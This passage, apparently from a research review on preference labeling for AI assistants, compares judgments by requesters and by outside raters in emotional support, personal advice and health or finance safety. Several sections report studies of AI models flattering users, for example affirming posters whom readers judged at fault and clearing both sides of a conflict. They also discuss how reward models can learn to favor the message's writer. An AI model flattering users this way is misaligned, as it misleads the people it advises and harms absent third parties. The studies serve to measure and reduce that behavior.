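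A developer who relied on the readers would have lost useful information. The participants' ratings differed among the chatbots, and the differences depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy. The readers' ratings only set one chatbot apart from the others. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared average scores instead of individual conversations, the readers' correlation with participants rose to 0.97, but a single chatbot far from the others can produce a correlation that high. The correlation between the two rank orders was 0.61 and not statistically significant. Averaging was much less effective here than in Voorhees's study, where it kept the rankings of search systems nearly unchanged.

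Hidden context can't explain all of the readers' difficulty, because GPT-4 read the same conversations and matched the participants' rankings more closely. Some of the readers may have been careless. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected 244 of the 964 assignments after checking for suspicious completion times and contradictory answers, but they may not have caught all the careless work. GPT-4 also had detailed instructions. More careful readers with better instructions might therefore close part of the gap, but even a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the participants' rankings. A model also isn't always a good substitute for the requester, since GPT-5.2's predictions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were weak.

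The participants were acting, so the study is limited evidence about people with real troubles. Someone pretending to have lost a job doesn't need comforting and may judge the chatbot mostly by whether it made sense, which a reader can judge too. The gap between the two judgments could be wider for people who really have lost a job. The chatbots also date from around 2020 and 2021. Two replies from current assistants are likely to differ in subtler ways, which may make them harder for a reader to judge.

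### Ratings from third parties and from recipients

Much of the evidence that AI replies sound empathetic comes from raters who hadn't written the messages being answered. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 raters in total. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five about good experiences and five about bad ones. Raters compared a reply from GPT-4 with one from a person.

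In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis line. Raters gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. GPT-4's lead was 0.83 points when raters didn't know who wrote each reply and 0.38 when the replies were accurately labeled. Raters preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, so their written replies may understate their skill.

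Nobody had submitted these accounts hoping for a reply, so no requester could say whether GPT-4's replies were comforting. Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for people who receive the empathy directly.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had recipients judge the replies themselves. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with, and each later received a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers labeled the reply as human or AI, sometimes falsely, and asked how heard it made the person feel. A University of Southern California press release (USC, 2024) reports that people felt more heard by the AI's replies but less heard when they believed an AI had written them. The two effects roughly canceled out.

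The Korean course notes *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* reanalyze the published data from 455 recipients. The reply's true author accounted for 4.4% of the variation in how heard people felt, and the author named on the label accounted for 6.0%. If the groups were about equal in size, replies written by AI scored roughly 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, and replies labeled as AI scored roughly 0.7 points lower. The label had little effect on whether people thought the reply described their situation accurately (1.4% of the variation), but more effect on how connected they felt to its writer (7.7%).

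Third parties and recipients both preferred the AI's text when they didn't know its source. Once the text was accurately labeled, the AI kept a little under half of its lead among third parties and almost none among Yin and colleagues' recipients. Recipients may have more reason to care whether a person was listening. But the two studies used different models, human writers and questions, so comparing them can't show that being the recipient caused the difference.

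Later results from recipients were more favorable to AI. In the last of four experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose whether a person or an AI should reply to each. They chose a person 58.4% of the time. When they later read replies accurately labeled as human or AI, they rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher, both for empathy and for how heard they felt. However, each person rated the human reply and the AI reply to different situations, so these ratings were not preference labels.

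The size of the AI's lead also depended on who wrote the human replies. In an earlier experiment by Wenger and colleagues, where students imagined themselves in supplied situations, AI replies scored 0.83 points higher in empathy than replies by undergraduate research assistants. The lead was only 0.18 points in another experiment, which reused Ovsyannikova and colleagues' replies from crisis line volunteers and hand-picked writers.

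Recipients who know they are talking to a machine don't all react the same way. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user called the imitation of empathy "annoying", while another found a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated.

This matters less when a developer is comparing two AI replies, because if the requester knows that both came from a machine, any penalty should apply to both and mostly cancel out. It matters more when a dataset mixes human and AI answers. Hiding the source shows which text people prefer, while revealing it shows how users would receive the reply in a product where they know they are talking to an AI.

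None of these studies had requesters and outside raters judge the same pair of replies under the same conditions, so they can't show how often an outside label would be wrong. Measuring this would require the paired design used for search queries, applied to messages people wrote because they wanted a reply.

### Comfort and agreement

Someone who writes in distress usually wants kindness, but a kind reply can confirm a damaging guess. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of behavior in supportive replies, which can occur together.

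| Behavior | What it includes | Example from the scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Acknowledging feelings, calming the person, affirming their worth | "It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed." |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining a reaction, questioning the person's view of who is to blame | "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?" |
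| Endorse | Agreeing about other people's motives or blame, or making the emotion more intense | "They clearly don't respect you." |

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people were venting or looking for advice. It replied to each post three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing than the default. The friend's replies endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist's did the opposite. The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to present a guess about someone's motives or the future as fact. People who were venting received more endorsement than people who wanted advice.

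To find out who could recognize these behaviors, Chi and colleagues had two raters from a professional counseling program score 60 of the replies. They also had 94 adults in the United States score the same 60 replies and 30 others, with about three adults scoring each reply.

| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained rater with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Trained raters' average with Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
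| Trained raters' average with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Trained raters' average with lay raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay rater with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The scores are kappas that give partial credit for near misses, except in the last row, which uses a slightly different measure. Individual lay raters hardly agreed about endorsement. By majority vote, they found 18 (60%) of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. When there was no endorsement, they marked it absent 86% of the time.

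The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge. Their agreement was a modest 0.40, and with so few replies the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The lay raters' average matched the trained average about as well as the trained raters matched each other, although averaging removes some random error, which favors the lay raters in this comparison. Endorsement seems hard for everyone to judge, and using several raters helps. The two models matched the trained average more closely, but Chi and colleagues caution that AI judges may share blind spots with the models whose replies they score.

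Lay raters found all three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 out of 4 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues conclude that such ratings can miss the difference in endorsement. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that raters were indifferent to endorsement. Suppose a lay rater gave a full extra point to any reply that presented a guess about motives or the future as fact. If such replies were 13 percentage points more common from the friend, the friend's average would rise by only 0.13, close to the researchers' estimated difference of 0.10. Raters who ignored endorsement and raters who liked it a lot could both have produced these averages. Comparing the ratings of replies with and without endorsement would separate the two explanations.

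The paper's title refers to users and their preferences, but the raters read posts by other people. Nobody asked the Reddit posters which reply they preferred or measured how anyone felt afterwards, so the study can't show that people prefer replies that are bad for them. The concern about harm comes from older research into co-rumination, in which friends keep going over a problem together and can prolong the distress. Some posters also deserve endorsement. A person whose employer has withheld their wages may be better off hearing that this is wrong than being asked to consider the employer's point of view.

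### What the writer does not know either

Suppose a man writes, "My sister had a birthday dinner and didn't invite me. She's obviously cutting me out of her life. I feel sick about it." Reply A calls the sister's behavior cruel and tells him she has shown how she feels about him. Reply B acknowledges that being left out hurts, then asks whether she has mentioned the dinner.

Only the man knows whether "sick" means humiliated, angry or afraid of losing her. He also knows whether B came across as kind or as taking his sister's side, while an outside rater can only guess at both.

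But the man doesn't know why his sister left him out. She may have been cutting him off, or her husband may have organized the dinner and invited only her friends from work. Reply A presents the first explanation as fact, and the man would find it hard to notice this because he already believes it. He might feel understood, give A the higher rating and stop calling his sister. She would be affected too, but she doesn't get to rate the replies.

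The evidence for this second problem is weaker than the evidence that outsiders misread feelings. According to USC, people who received AI replies reported more hope and less distress, but they were reacting to a reply they had just read. The crossword players rated a fluent model highly without solving more of the puzzle, which shows that satisfied users can be wrong about how much a tool helped, though a family quarrel has no answer key to check against. Experiments on flattering advice in conflicts test the problem more directly.

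An outside rater can check for the mistake in A without knowing more about the family, by comparing the reply with the message and answering a narrow question such as "Does the reply present another person's motives as fact?" This is easier to answer consistently than "Which reply is more supportive?", but the trained raters' disagreement suggests getting more than one opinion, preferably from people who have practiced on examples.

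As with the health questions, the developer can use the raters' check to rule out A, then use the man's preference to choose among the replies that pass, including warmer versions of B. Chi and colleagues' results suggest that such replies are possible, since the therapist's replies endorsed less than the friend's and were at least as soothing.

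## Personal advice: when the requester's approval is not enough

Advice about a conflict, a relationship or shared money usually affects somebody who isn't in the conversation. One Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed and broke. GPT-4o replied that this was "unconventional" but seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The girlfriend, who may have been paying for both of them, doesn't get to rate that reply. The user knows far more about the relationship than an outside rater, but also has a reason to like the reply. An outside rater has no such reason, but reads only the user's side of the story and loses nothing if the advice turns out badly.

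Questions about money can be just as one-sided. Someone who asks whether to put the family savings into a friend's restaurant may want to hear yes. A rater knows that restaurants often fail, but can't tell whether the family could afford the loss. The spouse who owns half the savings may not know about the question.

### Measuring flattery without an answer key

Tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, usually check whether the model accepts a false claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France". A question about a girlfriend has no factual answer to check against, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' advice with other people's. It measures "social sycophancy", defined as excessive preservation of the user's face, sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others.

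Eleven models answered 3,027 open-ended advice questions that people had also answered. GPT-4o then marked each answer for three behaviors. On a sample, its labels matched the majority label from three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
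| Accepts the user's framing of the situation | 88% | 60% |

These behaviors aren't always faults. When a woman with a baby asked how to be more confident making friends, one person just told her to join a mother-and-baby group, while a model first said that feeling awkward was normal. She might reasonably have preferred the model's answer.

Affirmation is harder to defend in the next set of requests, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. Readers had judged the poster at fault in every case. The models still showed the three behaviors 46 percentage points more often, on average, than the top human replies.

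A model could also disagree with Reddit without flattering anyone, so Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the poster. They had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side, then asked the models to judge both versions. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

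This test depends less on Reddit users' moral judgments, but the models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", so a model that blamed neither person had to answer "not at fault" for both. Cheng and colleagues also assume that people would endorse only one side. That seems likely for someone who has heard both accounts, but an outside rater usually sees only one, and might also sympathize with whichever narrator wrote it.

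### Do preference labels reward flattery?

Cheng and colleagues also looked for these behaviors in existing preference datasets. Across 1,445 advice requests from three datasets, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. In 10,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, 5% of the preferred answers and 4% of the rejected ones validated the user, while 47% and 41% were indirect. In both sets, preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

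These gaps are small. Assuming the two answers in a pair validate the user independently of each other, 38% and 33% imply that the validating answer won about 55% of the pairs in which only one validated. A reward model can still learn a small, consistent advantage, and training can then shift the assistant's behavior far in that direction.

The result provides little evidence about outside raters, because most of the labels came from people judging answers to something they had typed themselves. An earlier version of the study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), drew 946 of its 1,404 advice requests from the PRISM dataset, whose participants rated answers in conversations they had started. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers also judged replies to their own messages, although they had often invented the need behind them.

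Preference labels may also not be the main cause of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at successive stages of training. Their average scores on the ELEPHANT measures were 41% to 53% before they learned to answer requests, 75% to 84% after training on example answers, and 74% to 88% after training on preference labels. Preferred answers did score higher than rejected ones on a measure of sycophancy taken from the models' internal activity. Labels may also have contributed indirectly, because many of the example answers came from larger models that had been through preference training. Even so, a developer who corrects only the preference labels may leave most of the flattery in place.

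Labels can correct part of this problem. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on pairs of answers in which the preferred one validated the user only when the human answer had. Before the training, the model validated users who asked for general advice 59 percentage points more often than people did, and afterwards 12 points less often. The training barely changed how often the model accepted the user's framing. It seems easier to train a model out of sympathetic openings than to train it to notice that the user's account might be wrong.

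### What flattering advice does to the person who asked

In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people in the United States recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it with an AI model for eight turns. For some participants the model endorsed what they had done, and for the others it disapproved.

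On seven-point scales, participants who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" (25% higher). They were half a point (10%) less willing to apologize, take the initiative or change their own behavior. They also rated its answers almost half a point higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

These participants had written the requests and knew the history, so a developer would normally treat their ratings as the standard. But training on those ratings would favor the flattering model, which was less likely to mention the other person's perspective and left participants less willing to make up with that person. Participants might also not notice the flattery, since they often described this model as objective or fair.

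Each participant talked to only one model, so the ratings aren't preference labels. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each chatted briefly with three unlabeled AIs, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the affirming AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Asking raters which AI they would rather keep talking to may therefore favor flattery more than asking which gave them better advice.

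Nobody established who had been right in the 800 conflicts in the *Science* experiment. Someone whose flatmate stole from them, for example, may have good reason not to apologize. Two companion experiments with 1,605 people partly address this problem by using four written dilemmas in which Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read a single reply. The flattering replies made them feel 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and 1 to 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship.

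All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same possibility in the closest available study to a replication, a preregistered test with 1,099 people that compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. After one conversation, the flattering AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The test measured different outcomes, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval, which could also explain why the flattering and neutral AIs had similar effects. If so, a reply that avoids taking sides may not help much unless it also brings up the other person's view.

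Warning people doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people talked to a flattering AI about a dispute, and each saw one of three banners or none. Warnings about flattery changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A developer who warns requesters before they rate responses may get more skeptical ratings from people who were influenced just as much.

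### Different answers from the same model

Most research on flattery uses programs that query models directly through an application programming interface (API), but the public mostly uses chat websites and apps. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same Reddit conflicts to four models both ways. They used 1,000 posts that readers had judged against the poster and 1,000 pairs of original and retold conflicts.

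| Share of flattering responses, all measures pooled | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek was the most flattering of the four through the API but only the third most flattering on the websites. The largest difference was in the paired conflicts, where it cleared both narrators 82.3% of the time through the API and 43.0% on its website. Klem and Peters ran every website request three times and reached the same conclusion each time in 15 of 16 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They couldn't identify the cause, but companies often add instructions and other features to their websites that API users don't get.

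The ELEPHANT results came from APIs and similar developer tools, so the 48% figure may be higher or lower than the rate the public sees. Similarly, if raters compare answers that a developer collected through the API, they may never see the flattery that users get, in which case their labels can't train the reward model to penalize it. Developers should collect the answers from the product itself and record the date, since companies change these products often.

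### Are outside raters better judges?

The argument for outside raters is that their self-image isn't at stake, so they can notice when a reply never mentions the girlfriend or excuses two years of lying in one sentence. In the *Science* paper, models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of the 2,000 cases where Reddit readers had said the poster was wrong.

Much of this advantage depends on the instructions. Participants in the companion experiments had not lived through the conflicts, but when they imagined being the poster, they rated flattering replies 0.6 to 0.9 points higher for quality. People discussing their own conflicts showed a difference of about 0.5. The experiments used different materials, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but a rater who takes the requester's place seems to take on the requester's bias. Google told its search assessors to judge as if they had issued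 the query, which works for search results, but for a quarrel the form also needs a question about the other person.

Reddit readers who judge a dispute also lack context, because they all see the same account, written by one of the people involved. As Dietrich and List showed for juries, adding more readers can't correct evidence they all share. The account will usually favor its writer, though someone in an abusive relationship may have learned to blame themselves and write the post that way. A verdict against the poster is therefore usually stronger evidence than a verdict for the poster. In this respect, the verdicts against the poster in ELEPHANT are better evidence than the verdicts behind its retold conflicts, which were in the poster's favor. GPT-4o wrote the other side of those conflicts from the poster's account, so it couldn't include anything that only the other person knew.

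The crowd's verdicts also reflect its own morals. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier research found this forum unusually ready to clear posters, while other critics consider it too harsh. Models were more likely to recognize that a poster was at fault when the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend than when it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. According to Cheng and colleagues, this exaggerates a bias already present in the verdicts. A reward model trained on the verdicts could learn the same bias. The *Science* paper's conclusions held when paid crowdworkers replaced the Reddit readers. This makes the conclusions less dependent on one forum, but it doesn't show that either group judged the conflicts correctly.

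Outsiders can also be blunt without facing the consequences. One person wrote that a partner had started vaping and that everything he said felt like a lie, and a human reply began "End it." Cheng and colleagues use this as an example of a reply that isn't sycophantic, and it may have been good advice, but the stranger who wrote it loses nothing if it was wrong. Unlike the stranger or a paid rater, a friend might have to see both people again, and so has a reason to think about both of them before answering.

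### Skipping a sister's wedding

Suppose a woman writes, "My sister is getting married in May. She didn't ask me to be a bridesmaid, and the trip would cost me $1,400. Is it OK if I skip it?" Reply A tells her she doesn't owe anyone her attendance and that her sister has shown how little she values her. Reply B says she is free to stay home and that being passed over hurts. It also asks whether her sister knows about the cost, and mentions that missing the wedding may be hard to make up for later.

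| Question | Requester | Outside rater | Sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she afford the trip? | Knows | Can't tell | May not know |
| Did the reply understand why she is hurt? | Knows | Can only guess | Can only guess |
| Does the reply present a guess about the sister as fact? | May miss it if she believes the guess | Can check the text | Can say whether the guess is true |
| Why wasn't she a bridesmaid? | Can only guess | Can't tell | Knows |
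| How much would her absence hurt? | Can estimate from their history | Can only guess, probably from their own family | Knows best, though she may feel differently later |
| How much does a person owe a sister? | Has her own view | Has a view, which isn't relevant | Has her own view |

Suppose the sister left the requester out because she knew money was tight and didn't want her to have to buy a dress. Reply A would be wrong about the most important fact in the dispute. The requester might still prefer A, and a rater who considers big weddings a waste of money might agree with her. Their agreement would make the label look reliable, even though neither knows the sister's reason.

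An outside rater should therefore mark A down for presenting a guess as fact, but should not judge the choice about the wedding. The requester can say whether B reflects what she meant and whether its suggestions fit her budget. If she answers for her sister, the developer should record that answer as a guess, as it should when the son answers for his mother.

Asking the sister to rate the replies would mean showing her a private message. A developer could instead recruit pairs of siblings who have already settled a similar dispute. Each would write their own account, then read the replies to their sibling's account. This would show how often a reply was wrong about the absent person, though siblings who have made up are probably easier cases than those who haven't.

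The sister's interests should count, but she shouldn't get a veto. If the requester is skipping the wedding because the groom once assaulted her, a reply that supports her decision may be right even if it disappoints her sister.

Developers can also test the reward model without involving either sister. They rewrite the request from the bride's side ("My sister may skip my wedding because I didn't make her a bridesmaid") and score several replies to each version, including one that blames the sister who didn't write it. A reply that blames neither sister could reasonably score highest for both versions. If the blaming reply scores highest for both, the reward model probably favors whoever wrote the message.

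## Giving raters facts about the requester

An outside rater can't tell whether a requester can afford the trip to her sister's wedding, but the developer could ask her and pass on the answer. Developers can give raters such facts in several ways, listed here from cheapest to most expensive: ask raters to imagine the requester, match raters to requesters, attach a profile, attach earlier conversations, or have the requester write down what a good answer must do. The cheaper methods add little information, and the others take the requester's time or reduce her privacy.

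### Imagining the requester, or resembling them

Asking raters to imagine the requester takes one sentence in the instructions. OpenAI did something similar when it told InstructGPT's contractors to infer what the user meant. Raters then know whose standpoint to take, so one who loves cooking may hesitate to choose five full recipes for a requester's father. But they still don't know the facts of the requester's situation, such as that the father left the oven on overnight.

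Different raters may imagine different people behind the same request. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had language models play customers with assigned personality traits who wanted to book a hotel or a restaurant. Two annotators read each of 175 pairs of these conversations and chose the assistant they thought the customer would have found more satisfying. They gave the same answer on 47.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of only 0.19. Ties caused some of the disagreement, since the annotators agreed 65.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30, when neither had answered "about the same".

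The customers were simulated, so nobody could tell which annotator was right. But two raters who agree on only 65.1% of pairs can match a requester's choices at most 82.6% of the time on average.

Matching raters to requesters is harder, because the developer has to know something about both. Matching helps if people with similar backgrounds notice similar things, but demographic matching barely improved how well raters recognized the emotions in social media posts. Matching on experience might work better. A woman who also cooks for an aging parent seems more likely to think of the oven than a stranger of the same age and race. But to match people by a diagnosis or a debt, the developer has to record who has one.

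The rater who most closely matches a requester is the same person at a later date. In a small pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, one annotator predicted how participants had labeled their own conversations. One of the seven conversations happened to be the annotator's own from weeks before. The annotator got 80.5% of the yes/no labels and 60.0% of the choices between two answers right for that conversation, compared with 73.4% and 63.6% for the other six. One conversation is very little evidence, but requesters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also repeated only 68% of their choices, so even a perfectly matched rater would often give a different label.

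### Attaching a profile to health and money questions

Giving raters a profile of the requester's circumstances makes their ratings context-aware rather than context-blind. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured the difference a profile makes by scoring the same answers with and without one.

Researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance, used language models to turn them into general questions, and kept 48 of the questions. In one, a person whose drinking seems normal to them asks how to tell whether it is becoming a problem. The questions contained no facts about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

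People with postgraduate degrees who reported working in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. They filled in 14 facts about each client, including income, debt, health, family and education. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as poor health, little money and nobody to turn to. For each of eight topics, the researchers kept three profiles at each level of vulnerability.

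OpenAI's o3 model scored the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, first for a general user and then for particular clients. The table gives the range of average scores across the three models that wrote the answers.

| Profile shown to the judge | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6–5.0 | 5.0–5.1 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.4–5.8 | 5.1–5.4 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.4–4.9 | 4.0–4.5 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9–3.2 | 2.8–3.0 |

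For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with low vulnerability, the same answers scored slightly higher than they had without a profile. The average across the three vulnerability levels would fall by only 0.4 to 1.0 points, which would hide much of this difference.

One invented client, Aisha, is 17 and has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a bit less and weighing yourself once or twice a week, which for her could contribute to a relapse. It advised anyone with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end. A rater without Aisha's profile would see a cheap and sensible plan.

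The case of James is less convincing. He earns $18,000 a year from gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the answer recommends a savings account while his debt costs him far more in interest. But the answer recommends this only while he decides, and its next step is to pay off any debt that charges more than about 7% or 8%. A financial adviser might well have scored it higher than o3 did.

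Real users often mention some of their circumstances, which could make a separate profile unnecessary. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question and collected new answers. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. This was still below the context-blind score, by 0.7 to 0.9 points in finance and 1.3 to 1.4 in health. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, though what people say they would mention may differ from what they actually type.

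### How far to trust the drop

The study's main limitation is that nobody checked o3's scores against the judgments of doctors or financial advisers. The instructions for context-aware scoring also allowed o3 to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. That rule could account for up to half of the two-point drop.

A judge might also mark an answer down after reading any list of troubles, even one unrelated to the question. *UXBench Pro* (2026) describes a useful check for this. An evaluator preferred answers written without knowledge of the user in 62.5% of comparisons when it had no profile, and in 54.8% when it had the user's true profile. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this shift, so about 3 of the 7.7 percentage points came from having any profile. The match between profile and user explained 66% of the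 effect for users who expressed themselves a lot, but only 34% for those who said little. A developer who attaches profiles should therefore give some raters another person's profile and see how much their labels change.

Anything shown to the rater must also be included in the reward model's input. Otherwise the model will learn the majority's choice, as it did with ibuprofen, and score the weight-loss plan highly even for Aisha.

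### Predicting somebody else's preference

A requester's profile helps raters judge whether a response is safe more than it helps them judge whether the requester would like it. A doctor who reads Aisha's profile can tell that tracking her weight is risky, but not whether she likes blunt advice.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), people read descriptions of others and predicted their responses to particular situations. They were right 63.3% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 at 62.3%. For predictions made with high certainty, people were right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4 79.2%. The descriptions were probably too thin for many of the questions. But even patients' relatives, who know far more than any profile contains, predicted treatment choices correctly only 68% of the time. Raters with a profile therefore need a way to mark "cannot judge".

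Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested profiles based on real people. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and had a language model list facts about 47 users, such as being a Java developer or preferring bullet points. They paired these users with 41 requests from another dataset, and three annotators marked which facts should affect the answer. The annotators then compared a generic answer with one that used the relevant facts.

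The three raters judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than the generic ones. Their agreement was modest (weighted kappa 0.31), and ordinary raters might agree even less, because the researchers picked these three after they had agreed reasonably well in a pilot. The WildChat users did not write the 41 requests or rate any answers. The 54.6% could therefore mean that the facts didn't improve the answers, or that strangers couldn't tell when they did.

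Language models rated the personalized answers higher than the annotators did, and even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the annotators'. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the requester, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but this made little difference to the annotators. A developer who uses a model to judge answers against a profile may therefore train the assistant to repeat the profile to the requester.

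Profiles should also contain facts and habits instead of personality labels. When Shoaeinaeini and colleagues told assistants that a customer was disagreeable, two of the three models became hostile in return. In 68% of these comparisons, judges preferred an assistant that knew nothing about the customer. An assistant told only to adapt to the customer's behavior avoided the problem. The study tested assistants, but raters who see the word "disagreeable" may also picture a caricature.

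### Using what the requester has already said

Earlier conversations can provide facts about real requesters. For example, the woman who wants dinners for her father may have asked the assistant last month about devices that switch off an oven. The whole history is a lot for raters to read, so developers usually have a model condense it into a profile.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdwork platform. The users donated their complete histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers on Kempermann and colleagues' seven-point scale. Each conversation received the score of its least safe answer, and the researchers called a score of 3 or below high-risk.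 About one in five health conversations was high-risk when scored without the user's history.

Another model then searched each user's earlier conversations for lasting facts that could affect their health, such as a chronic illness or a family situation. The researchers could rescore only the 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, that took place after the user had mentioned such a fact.

| Country | Conversations rescored | High-risk without history | High-risk with history | Low-risk conversations that became high-risk |
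|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 26.3% |

With the history, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe in isolation became high-risk, while only 5.6% to 9.9% of those that had seemed high-risk no longer did.

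Conversations about fitness changed most, with an increase of 26 to 30 points. In one, the assistant's suggestion to lift heavy weights to tone muscles scored 6. The score fell to 1 when the judge learned that the user had had surgery on the small intestine and could get a hernia. In another conversation, ordinary advice about growing closer to a relative fell from 7 to 1 because the user had said that this relative abused them as a child. Raters who didn't know these facts had no reason to send either conversation to an expert.

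The rule about adding or taking off a point applied here too, but it probably didn't cause the increase. The judge also scored how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it. The rule doesn't apply to these three scores, and all of them moved toward greater risk in every country. The judge might still react this way to any list of illnesses, which a test with other users' profiles could show.

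The participants were crowdworkers willing to sell their chat histories, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young men. The rescored conversations were also already riskier than the rest. For both reasons, the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in these countries or elsewhere. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had flagged and found a specific fault in each, but this doesn't show what risks the judge missed. The scores also measure risk rather than harm, and nobody knows whether the user who had had surgery ever lifted the weights.

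These data don't show steady progress with newer models, though better models may still reduce the problem. The high-risk share without history rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but that drop is based on few conversations. Newer models also served later conversations, so differences in topics and users may account for some of the rise.

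A profile taken from conversations can also be wrong. In the WildChat study, annotators were unsure about many of the facts the model had extracted. A little over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In others, the model mistook the content of a task for information about the user. It credited one person with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter. The researchers also treated everyone at the same internet address as one user, so some profiles may describe a whole household. They trained a small model to find unsupported facts and sent those back for revision. In a test on 250 facts, annotators' acceptance rose from 58% to over 90%.

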